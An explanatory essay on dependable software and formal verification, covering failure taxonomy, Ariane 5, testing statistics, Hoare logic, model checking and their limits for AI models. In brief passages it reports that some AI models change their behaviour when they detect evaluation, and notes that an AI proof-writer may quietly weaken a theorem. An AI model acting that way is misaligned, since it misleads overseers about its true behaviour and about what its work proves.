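# Formal verification and dependable software engineering, and what it would take to apply them to AI

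## What makes software dependable, and why testing alone cannot show it

Dependable software is software that people have good reason to rely on. The standard is modest for most programs, since a user can restart a word processor that crashes. It is much higher for software that steers an airliner, shuts down a nuclear reactor or keeps trains apart, because a single mistake can kill people. For such software, engineers write specifications, which are precise and usually mathematical statements of what a system must or must not do. They use formal verification to prove mathematically that the system meets its specification, normally with a computer checking the proof. They also choose programming languages that make some mistakes impossible, isolate components from one another, and add backup components and monitors to deal with the mistakes that remain.

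These methods were developed for programs that people wrote line by line. Companies now also rely on large learned models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which write code and act on computers. How much of the assurance these methods provide can extend to learned models is an open question. It has several parts, because proving something about a program that a model wrote differs from proving something about the model itself.

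### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers use the words *failure*, *error* and *fault* in a strict sense. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is the event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A programmer's slip is a fault from the day it enters the code, but it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and many errors never reach the outside of the system. A program can also match its specification exactly and still fail, because the specification described the system's function badly.

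Avižienis and colleagues define *reliability* as continuity of correct service and *safety* as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. *Security* combines confidentiality, protection against unauthorised changes, and availability to authorised users. A system can easily have one of these properties without another. For example, a railway signal that sticks at red is unreliable, but the trains waiting in front of it are safe. *Dependability* is the umbrella term, and a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. What counts as acceptable varies with the use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) adds that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so anyone who claims that a system is dependable has to specify the respects and conditions they mean.

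The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996 when a dormant software fault turned into a failure. The software in its guidance units came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine for aligning the motion sensors before launch, which served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the routine converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The developers had identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin made an overflow impossible, which was true on Ariane 4.

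Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number based on that velocity became too large for the format it was being converted to, and the computer in the back-up guidance unit stopped. The active unit, which had identical hardware and software, stopped a fraction of a second later for the same reason. It sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket broke up about two seconds later. Here the unprotected conversion was the fault, the oversized number was the error, and the loss of guidance data was the failure of the unit. The back-up unit did not help because the designers had included it to guard against random hardware breakdowns, and both units contained the same mistake.

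### How much testing would be enough

The Board wanted engineers to presume that software is faulty until the best current methods can demonstrate that it is correct. It found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed this fault. But finding a fault with tests is much easier than showing that no serious one remains.

Software does not wear out, but it can be given a failure rate because its inputs arrive unpredictably and occasionally one triggers a fault, as Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose that every hour of operation carries the same small probability *p* of failure, and that the hours are independent of one another. The chance of *n* hours without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*pn*). After *n* hours without a failure,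 the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For 99 per cent confidence, it is about 4.6/*n*.

| Failure rate to show (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed, 95% confidence | Running time for one copy |
|---|---|---|
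| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Testing can support modest reliability claims. For equipment that acts only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown system, testers count demands instead of hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) provides tables in which 3,000 demands without a failure support a claim of less than one failure per thousand demands.

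The bottom row applies to aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours probably the most frequently quoted requirement, though the rule they cite excluded software faults. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a given critical system over 30 years. Engineering alone cannot determine what rate to require. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares the
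 requirement to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in exchange for mobility.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected wait for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It is 10 billion hours, or 1,141,550 years, with one copy and still 114 years with 10,000. Fault-tolerant systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

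Bayesian statistics does not solve the tester's problem either. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without a failure should give even odds on another *t* hours without one. Even odds on a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing first. A shorter test is enough only for someone who was already almost convinced. In one of their examples, a person who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million beforehand, and that belief would need its own evidence.

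Repairing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often are found and fixed first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

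All of these figures rest on the favourable assumptions that the failure rate stays constant, the trials are independent, the testers notice every failure, and test inputs occur with the same frequencies as inputs in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that this match must be exact. They describe software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. Its maintainers would normally leave that mode out of the operating records. If the combination turns up occasionally at a new site, the software will fail there, however long its record without failures. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors jammed the signals, the program soon stopped working properly.

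Some software is very reliable. American telephone switches were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini accept such records as evidence of reliability. The records accumulate when very many copies run for years, but by then people have already relied on the product.

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 test prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, its harm rate is below about 0.57 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that such a result shifts the odds towards a harm rate of 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent by a factor of almost 14, but towards 0.05 per cent over 0.1 per cent by a factor of only 1.3. Rates far below these still matter because deployed language models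 handle billions of queries a day, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out. That paper tries to estimate rates too low to measure by counting failures. It measures how likely each test query is to produce a bad response and extrapolates from the riskiest ones. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries.

The assumption that test conditions are realistic is also less reliable for AI. An ordinary program rarely behaves differently because someone is testing it, but AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some AI models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

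### A system, an environment and a property

A proof covers all the inputs at once, so it doesn't require running each one. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many to run, but a few lines of algebra may show what it does on all of them.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defines a verification problem using a model of the system, *S*, a model of its environment, *E*, and a property, Φ. The verifier checks whether *S* satisfies Φ in *E* and answers yes or no. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that writing *E* down separately makes the assumptions about the system's surroundings explicit.

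A "yes" holds only for a particular *S*, *E* and Φ, as Ariane 5 shows. If Φ is the property that the velocity conversion never overflows, the answer for the same *S* is yes when *E* is Ariane 4's trajectory but no when it is Ariane 5's. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so a proof based on that document could easily have assumed the wrong trajectory. The choice of Φ was also hazardous. The specification required the processor to shut down after any exception, meaning any operation the computer could not complete, and the processor did so. A proof that the unit met this requirement would have succeeded, but the rocket would still have been lost.

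*S* is a mathematical description of a program, not the physical machine that flies. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini had two reservations about proofs. Proofs may contain mistakes, though they expected better techniques to greatly reduce this problem. A proof also applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. That had changed by 2016, when *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* cited seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that researchers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. Their concern that the formal description may not match reality still applies.

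Shaw (2026) argues in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that a specification describes a machine, whereas people want something fit for a purpose in the world, and much of what they know about that purpose is never written down. Shaw concludes that for much software, "good enough" is a better goal than formal correctness. This argument is persuasive where someone can notice a failure and repair it easily, but much less so for a flight computer.

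### Written code and trained weights

Shaw also warns against equating a system with its code. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file, which is data, not a program, and caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers. Almost everything that determines a learned model's behaviour is data in some sense.

Programmers write each instruction for a reason, and a reviewer can ask what a line is for and check whether it does that. But a neural network's behaviour depends on stored numbers, called weights, that nobody chooses. The program that runs the network is fairly short. It multiplies the input by the weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this through many layers. A large language model has billions of weights, and a training procedure adjusts them step by step until the outputs fit a vast collection of examples better.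 No one wrote a specification for these weights, and the examples only indicate what the model should do on the inputs they contain.

For such a model, *S* is the easiest of the three ingredients of a verification problem to specify, because the weights sit in a file and the arithmetic is well defined, though the model's size makes it hard to reason about. Φ is harder to supply, because nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian or which answers are honest. *E* may include anything a person could type. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* says the main difference from traditional software is that its correctness is defined relative to a fixed and known machine model, while designers know the environments of AI systems only in part. The paper suggests proving that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which avoids modelling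 the real environment but guarantees less about what will happen there.

A neural network is a mathematical function, so some exact claims about it can be proved. For example, it is sometimes possible to prove that no change below a certain size to a given image will alter the label the network assigns. Such claims cover only a small fraction of what people want from a model, but they make Shaw's description of generative AI too strong as a blanket statement. Shaw describes its outputs as sophisticated predictions, about which only probabilistic assurances are possible.

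The concept of a fault is also hard to apply to AI models. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the failure is plain, but engineers can seldom identify the weights responsible, as the Ariane investigators could identify an unprotected conversion. The usual remedy is more training, which changes weights that other behaviours also depend on. Littlewood and Strigini worried that repairing ordinary software might introduce a new fault, and saw no way to rule that out except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. After retraining, engineers have to restart the count of failure-free trials for the whole model.

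## Writing a specification and proving that a program meets it

Each instruction in an ordinary program has an exact effect, so we can work out what the whole program does without running it. The usual method is to attach statements about the variables to points in the program's text and then prove that each statement holds whenever the program reaches that point. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the idea to papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969.

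### Preconditions, postconditions and assignments

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced a notation that textbooks now write as {P} C {Q} and call a Hoare triple. C is a piece of code. The precondition P is a statement about the variables before C runs, and the postcondition Q is a statement about them afterwards. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. Together P and Q form a specification. Whoever uses C has to ensure P and can then rely on Q.

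Programs change their data mostly through assignments such as x := x + 3, which gives x a new value three higher than the old one. The rule for assignments is

{Q[e/x]} x := e {Q}

where Q[e/x] stands for Q with the expression e in place of every x. Suppose x should be greater than 10 after x := x + 3. Putting x + 3 in place of x turns "x > 10" into "x + 3 > 10", so x has to be greater than 7 beforehand. The rule works backwards from the desired result, which looks odd at first, but it needs nothing more than substitution.

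The condition x > 7 is the weakest precondition, the least demanding one that guarantees the result. The condition x > 20 would also guarantee it, but would exclude starting values that work. If wp(C, Q) denotes the weakest precondition of C for Q, the assignment rule becomes

wp(x := e, Q) = Q[e/x]

For two instructions in a row, wp(C₁; C₂, Q) = wp(C₁, wp(C₂, Q)), so the calculation starts with the last instruction and works backward. For example, the program t := x; x := y; y := t should end with x = b and y = a. This requires x = b and t = a before the last assignment, y = b and t = a before the middle one, and y = b and x = a at the start. The program therefore swaps the values of x and y.

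To prove {P} C {Q}, one calculates wp(C, Q) and shows that P implies it. This implication, called a proof obligation, is a purely logical statement that no longer contains the program.

### Loops

A loop can run any number of times, so nobody can work back through it one pass at a time. Hoare's rule for loops relies on an invariant I, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the top of the loop:

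If {I and B} S {I}, then {I} while B do S {I and not B}.

If one pass through the loop's body S preserves the invariant I whenever the loop's condition B is true, then any number of passes preserves I. So if I is true before the loop starts, then when the loop stops, I is still true and B is false.

Hoare's example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. The program sets r to x and q to 0. As long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. It is true at the start because x = x + y × 0, and each pass through the loop preserves it because (r − y) + y × (q + 1) equals r + y × q. When the loop stops, r is less than y, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

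Hoare proved this for all non-negative x and y, including y = 0, even though division by zero has no answer. The proof still holds because the triple covers only runs that finish, and when y is 0 the loop subtracts zero forever. Hoare acknowledged that these rules gave no basis for proving that a program finishes. The usual solution is to find a termination measure, a whole-number expression that is never negative and gets smaller on every pass. In the division program, r is such a measure only if y > 0, so trying to prove termination shows that this precondition is missing.

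Finding a measure can take ingenuity. In a letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), the computer scientist W. D. Maurer describes a short program that sorts 100 numbers by swapping neighbours as its position I moves up and down the list. An expert colleague could not work out why it always stopped. Maurer thought of a measure while driving home. If U is the number of pairs in the wrong order, neighbours or not, then 2U − I + 99 falls on every pass. A step forward lowers it by 1. A swap lowers 2U by 2, which outweighs the 1 added by a step back.

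### A worked example: binary search

Binary search looks for a value, the key, in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range where the key could be. The array has n elements, at positions 0 to n − 1, and a[i] is the element at position i.

```
low := 0;  high := n − 1
while low ≤ high do
    mid := (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < key then low := mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key then high := mid − 1
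    else return mid
return "absent"
```

The precondition is that the array is in ascending order, meaning a[i] ≤ a[j] whenever 0 ≤ i ≤ j < n. The postcondition is that 0 ≤ m < n and a[m] = key if the program returns a position m, and that no element equals the key if it returns "absent". The postcondition should also require the array to be unchanged. Otherwise a program could meet the specification by writing the key to some position in the array and returning that position.

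The invariant is that low ≥ 0, high < n, every element before position low is smaller than the key, and every element after position high is larger. This leaves seven things to prove:

- The invariant is true at the start, because there are no elements before position 0 or after position n − 1.
- The position mid exists. If low ≤ high, then 2 × low ≤ low + high ≤ 2 × high, so halving and rounding down gives low ≤ mid ≤ high.
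- Raising low preserves the invariant. If a[mid] is smaller than the key, so is everything before it, because the array is in order.
- Lowering high preserves the invariant. If a[mid] is larger than the key, so is everything after it.
- The program returns mid only when a[mid] is neither smaller nor larger than the key, so the two are equal.
- An answer of "absent" is right. The loop has ended with low > high, so every position is before low or after high, and no element there equals the key.
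- The loop ends. The measure is high − low + 1, and each pass that continues the search reduces it to either high − mid or mid − low.

Jon Bentley proved a very similar program correct in *Programming Pearls* (1986) and also tested it. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported a bug in it that had escaped notice for two decades. Bloch had introduced the same bug into Java's standard library, where it went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

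The bug is in the line that calculates mid. The largest value that a signed 32-bit integer can hold is 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 1.6 billion, their sum is 3.1 billion, which is too large. In Java the sum wraps round to −1,194,967,296, and mid becomes −597,483,648. No such position exists, so the program stops with an error. In C the consequences are unpredictable.

The proof above is correct for a machine with unlimited integers. Its second step uses the fact that low + high is at least 2 × low, which is true of mathematical integers but not always of 32-bit ones. The proof can be made to hold for real machines by adding a precondition that n is at most 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion), or by calculating mid as low + (high − low)/2, which never produces a number greater than high.

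Hoare foresaw the problem in 1969 and offered three alternative axioms for overflow: the program never completes the operation, the result stays at the largest value, or the result wraps round. A proof that depends on one of them holds only on machines that behave that way. Under the first axiom, even the faulty binary search satisfies its Hoare triple, because the triple only constrains runs that finish. Bloch's first repair for C also assumed too much about the machine, because it added two signed numbers and the C standard leaves the result undefined if that sum overflows. Bloch corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

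Bloch concluded that programmers have to test a program as well as prove it correct. That is good advice, but a test would have exposed this bug only with an array of more than a billion elements, which was inconceivable in the 1980s. A proof that used 32-bit arithmetic would have failed at the faulty line.

### Refinement

For a large system, a list of preconditions and postconditions can be hard to follow. Engineers often write the specification as a simple abstract program instead and prove that the concrete program refines it, meaning that the abstract program allows every behaviour of the concrete one. The abstract program can leave choices open. For example, if an abstract search program may return any position that holds the key, a binary search and a scan from right to left both refine it, even when the key occurs twice and they return different positions.

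The two programs may also store their data differently. Suppose the abstract program keeps a set of numbers and the concrete one keeps a list, in which a number can appear more than once. The proof must state how the two are related, in this case that the set contains exactly the numbers in the list, and show that every operation preserves this relation. Adding a number to the end of the list preserves it, but deleting only the first copy of a number can break it. If the list is 3, 3 and the set is {3}, deleting 3 empties the set but leaves a 3 in the list. The attempted proof fails there, which reveals the bug.

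After a refinement proof, people can study the abstract program and apply their conclusions to the concrete one, provided the conclusions concern what happens in each individual run. Refinement may not preserve confidentiality. For example, if the abstract program may output any number, a concrete program that always outputs a secret password refines it. Proofs of confidentiality therefore need extra conditions.

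### Programs with pointers

Hoare named pointers as a real difficulty. A pointer is a variable that holds the address of a memory cell, and two pointers can hold the same address. Suppose the cell at address y contains 4 and a program stores 5 in the cell at address x. The cell at y now contains 5 if x and y are the same address, and still contains 4 otherwise. In a program with hundreds of pointers, someone writing a proof in Hoare's original logic would have to state for every pair whether the two can hold the same address.

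Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, avoids this. The statement x ↦ 4 describes a piece of memory consisting of one cell, at address x, that contains 4. The statement P ∗ Q means that the memory divides into two parts with no cell in common, and that P is true of one part and Q of the other. The example becomes

{x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 4} store 5 at x {x ↦ 5 ∗ y ↦ 4}

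The precondition implies that x and y differ, because a single cell cannot be in both parts. The *frame rule* generalises this. If {P} C {Q} holds, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R} also holds, as long as C does not assign to any variable mentioned in R. A proof about a procedure therefore has to describe only the memory the procedure uses, and everything else stays unchanged.

The same logic can establish memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. Every read, write or release of a cell needs a precondition that includes the cell. Once the program has released the cell at x, the proof can no longer rely on x ↦ 3, so it cannot justify using or releasing the cell again.

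### Proof assistants and automatic verifiers

Even a small program produces many obligations, and people now use computers to check them. One of the two main ways to do this is with a proof assistant such as Rocq, Isabelle or Lean. The user states a theorem and writes its proof as a series of commands, such as to treat two cases separately or to use a result proved earlier. The assistant displays what remains to be proved, and a small proof checker accepts or rejects each step. The specification can use almost any mathematics, but the work is slow. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, and seL4 took about 20 person-years.

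When a proof gets stuck in a proof assistant, the user can see exactly which statement remains to be proved but has to work out whether it is false or just hard to prove. Changing the program can also break proofs written for the old version. AI systems now write many of these proofs, and one AI agent wrote 7,800 lines of proof for a compiler in about four days. A machine-checked proof can still establish less than intended if its author, human or AI, has quietly weakened the theorem to make it easier to prove.

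Dafny, F* and Verus (a verifier for Rust) automate more of the work. The programmer writes the code along with its preconditions, postconditions and invariants. The verifier calculates the obligations and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied. For an obligation "P implies R", the solver looks for values that make P true and R false. If it shows that none exist, the obligation is proved.

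An example on the Dafny project's blog finds the whole-number square root of N. It starts with r = 0 and adds 1 to r as long as (r + 1)² ≤ N. The postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². The program is correct, but Dafny rejects it until the programmer adds the invariant r² ≤ N. After a loop, the solver can use only the invariant and the fact that the loop's condition is false. The false condition implies N < (r + 1)², but r² ≤ N has to come from the invariant.

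A rejection can mean that the specification is wrong, that the code is wrong, or that the solver needs a hint such as this invariant, and the programmer has to find out which. Small programs often need no hints. When the Dafny team removed every hint from 326 programs collected from GitHub, 243 still passed. In larger programs, a harmless edit such as renaming a variable can make the solver time out on an obligation it had previously proved in a second, because solvers use rules of thumb to guide their search. Users of a verifier also have to trust more software than users of a proof assistant do, because the solver and the program that generates the obligations are both much larger than a proof checker.

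### The debate over proving programs

Hoare expected proofs to save money, since testing often took more than half the time spent on a project. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was bound to fail. They wrote that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, retold it, simplified it and used the theorem elsewhere, not merely because a proof has been published. This process catches mistakes, though it took eleven years to catch a flawed proof of the four-colour conjecture. They argued that it cannot work for proofs about programs, which are so long, shallow and dull that nobody will read them.

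De Millo and colleagues also made more practical objections. People's requirements are informal, so turning them into a specification is an informal step that no proof can cover. Real specifications are enormous and change constantly. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates. Even a one-line change to a program might mean starting its proof again. They also feared that designers who trusted proofs would remove safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, had made no special provision for run-time errors, because verified programs should not have any. The conversion that engineers left unprotected on Ariane 5 later gave some support to this fear.

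Maurer replied that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet people trust the compiler and could come to trust a verifier in the same way. Maurer also denied that a small change ruins a proof. The proof of a program that calls a subroutine uses only the subroutine's specification, so most of it still holds when someone rewrites the subroutine. Another letter, from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, compared testing a program to checking a theorem in geometry on a few diagrams. In their response, De Millo and colleagues accused both of confusing algorithms with programs. They doubted that anyone would think as happily about a report writer buried in an accounting package as Maurer had about a neat sorting routine. They added that there was no objective evidence that proofs worked as well as testing.

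The critics were right about cost at the time. Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000 and admitted that the proof was not worth the money. Lamport, in a later note on *Letter to the Editor* (1979), said the critics had made some excellent observations, but complained that they had compared sensible engineering without any verification to a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

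Verifiers have succeeded on sizeable real programs, including CompCert and seL4, which De Millo and colleagues predicted would never happen. Their argument about social processes is also much weaker now. Vardi, in *Program Verification*, agrees that people have to examine proofs before accepting them, but points out that with a tool like Isabelle they can concentrate on its small logical core. People still have to examine the specification, so the critics' objection still applies to that step. Cost also remains an obstacle. Vardi considers how much to verify a business decision, with verification making more sense for the core of an operating system than for a dating app. He quotes Hoare's admission in 1995 that the world did not suffer much from the problems this research was meant to solve. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software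 engineering.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more fundamental objection in *Program verification* (1988). Algorithms are logical structures, so people can prove things about them, but a running program is a physical process, and Fetzer argued that no deduction can guarantee what a physical thing will do. He concluded that no method of guaranteeing a program's performance could be completely reliable, even in theory.

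The claim provoked many angry letters. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, quickly refutes the claim that verifying programs is impossible by pointing out that every real program provably satisfies a specification that is always true. This answers the literal claim but doesn't show whether a program meets a useful specification. The logician Jon Barwise gave a better reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He agreed that the theorems are about a mathematical model of the computer, and accused some of Fetzer's opponents of confusing the model with the computer itself. But the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics to the world, and bridge designers still rely on calculation. The value of the mathematics depends on how well the model fits, and Barwise thought that models of computers fit better than most because people build the machines and understand how they work.

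Fetzer's premise is correct, as the binary search bug illustrates, but it rules out only certainty about the machine. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) considers the argument valid only against someone who thinks that proofs make testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4 do not think so, and they still test the code that their proof assumes is correct, the configurations it does not cover, the system's speed, and whether the functions the system offers to other programs are the ones they intended.

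## Checking programs automatically: model checking and abstract interpretation

Model checkers and abstract interpreters work without the invariants or proof steps that a person has to supply to a proof assistant or a verifier like Dafny. A model checker explores every state that a model of a system can reach. An abstract interpreter works through the program's text, but calculates with sets of possible values instead of single values.

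### Exploring every state

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently proposed model checking in the early 1980s. An engineer describes a design as states and the transitions between them, which a program then explores.

Suppose two programs share a printer and use a flag to avoid printing at the same time. Each program is waiting, ready or printing. A waiting program becomes ready if the flag is down. A ready program raises the flag and starts printing. When it finishes, it lowers the flag and goes back to waiting. There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations of the two programs and the flag. The checker starts with both programs waiting and the flag down, follows every possible transition, and stops when it finds no new states.

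Engineers write the properties to check in temporal logic, which describes change over time. G p means that p is always true, and F p means that p is true now or at some later point. The requirement that the programs never print together is

G ¬(printing₁ ∧ printing₂)

This is a *safety property*, which here means only that something bad never happens. A *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually. For example, G (waiting₁ → F printing₁) means that whenever the first program is waiting, it will eventually print. Some temporal logics can also express what is possible, such as that the system can always return to its starting state.

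The printer design breaks the safety property in four steps. The first program sees the flag down, the second also sees it down, the first raises it and prints, and the second does the same. The checker returns this sequence as a counterexample. In *Turing Lecture*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis call counterexamples invaluable for debugging and report that some people use model checkers only to get them.

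Checking that the flag is down and raising it in a single indivisible step removes the bug. Only three states are then reachable, and the programs don't print together in any of them. But the liveness property fails, because the second program can print, finish and start again forever while the first one waits. The designer could fix this with a queue.

### State explosion

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with ten states each have 10¹⁰ combinations, and twenty have 10²⁰. Data has the same effect, since a single 32-bit number has more than four billion possible values. Clarke and Emerson's original search took time proportional to the square of the model's size. A later version takes time proportional to the size, but even that is too slow when the number of states is astronomical.

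In 1987 Ken McMillan, then a graduate student, realised that a checker could handle far more states by representing whole sets of them with formulas, an approach called symbolic model checking. In a system with 100 on/off switches, for example, the formula "switch 1 is on" describes 2⁹⁹ states, or about 6 × 10²⁹. The checker stores each formula as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests the switches in a fixed order, with identical parts merged. It calculates all the possible next states for a whole set at once. Two formulas for the same set always produce the same diagram, so the checker can easily detect when the set of reachable states has stopped growing. The diagrams are compact for many circuits but enormous for some functions, such as multiplication.

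Bounded model checking looks only for failures within some number of steps, *k*. The checker gives a solver the formula

Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

which describes a run that starts in an allowed state, follows the system's transitions and reaches a bad state. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is none, the system cannot fail within *k* steps, but it may fail later. For the first printer design, the solver finds nothing when *k* is 3 and finds the collision when *k* is 4.

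Neither technique works for every system, and Clarke and colleagues explain that state explosion is probably unavoidable in the worst case. So engineers also leave details out of their models.

### Model checking at Amazon

Amazon Web Services runs storage and databases on many computers that have to agree with one another even when some of them fail. Since 2011 its engineers have described some of these designs in TLA+, a specification language created by Leslie Lamport, or in PlusCal, a more program-like notation that translates into it. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, list what model checking found:

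| System | Part of the design | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (disk storage) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
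| Lock manager | Shared data structure | 223 | No bugs found, one missed |
| Lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug |

Tim Rath, who designed DynamoDB's replication, had tested the code with lost, duplicated and reordered messages and written informal proofs. Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on a cluster of ten machines, found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest counterexample was 35 steps long.

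These are the company's own accounts, and nobody ran a controlled comparison with extra testing or review. But *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes one persuasive case, a bug in an S3 algorithm that escaped several reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and specifying the algorithm, and the checker then found the bug in seconds. It also showed that the fix the team had already designed and reviewed did not work.

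The checker missed a liveness bug in the lock manager because the engineers had not set it to check liveness. Engineers also check a model with a limited number of machines, so they have to judge whether the result will hold for more. Newcombe's team tells colleagues who ask that it does not know whether the code implements the verified design.

The last problem has become smaller. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025) describes PObserve, a tool that checks logs from running systems to see whether the specification allows the recorded behaviour. This can reveal a mismatch between code and design, but only in runs that have taken place. For some critical code, engineers also prove properties of the code itself.

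The 2025 article also reports more difficulty with training. In the earlier accounts, engineers got useful results from TLA+ in two or three weeks, but as its use spread, many struggled with its mathematical style. Many teams now use P, a language in which they describe a system as state machines that send each other messages. The S3 team used it when redesigning the service so that a read always returns the latest write, and eliminated several design bugs early. Model checking can also make systems faster, because engineers can check a risky optimisation before building it. Using models in P and TLA+, engineers found a way to cut the network round trips needed to commit a transaction in the Aurora database from 2 to 1.5.

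Some failures involve no logical error. If a server slows down briefly, its clients may give up waiting and send their requests again, which adds load and slows it further. The system can remain unusable until someone reduces the load. Amazon's engineers now study such behaviour mostly with simulations, which estimate what is likely but don't cover every case.

Verification can also miss a bug when it relies on a wrong assumption. The TLA⁺ Foundation's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* includes an account from Intel, where engineers verified some areas early in the design. Only one bug of a certain kind reached finished chips in those areas, and the engineers missed it because they had accepted an unfounded claim that one piece of logic would never interact with certain protocols.

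### Why no tool can do everything

No automatic tool can be both sound and exact for every program. A sound tool never declares a property proved when it is false, and an exact tool also proves every property that is true.

No tool can always tell whether a program will ever divide by zero. If one could, it could also be used to tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 is impossible. To test a program P that contains no divisions, someone could add the instruction "calculate 1/0" at the end and run the tool on the new program, which divides by zero if and only if P finishes. Turing's result holds because, if a program H could always tell whether a program finishes, someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself, then loops forever if H predicts that D finishes and stops if H predicts that it doesn't. H would therefore be wrong about D.

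Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953, in what is now called Rice's theorem. He proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for all programs, whether a program has a given property that depends only on what the program computes. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none has.

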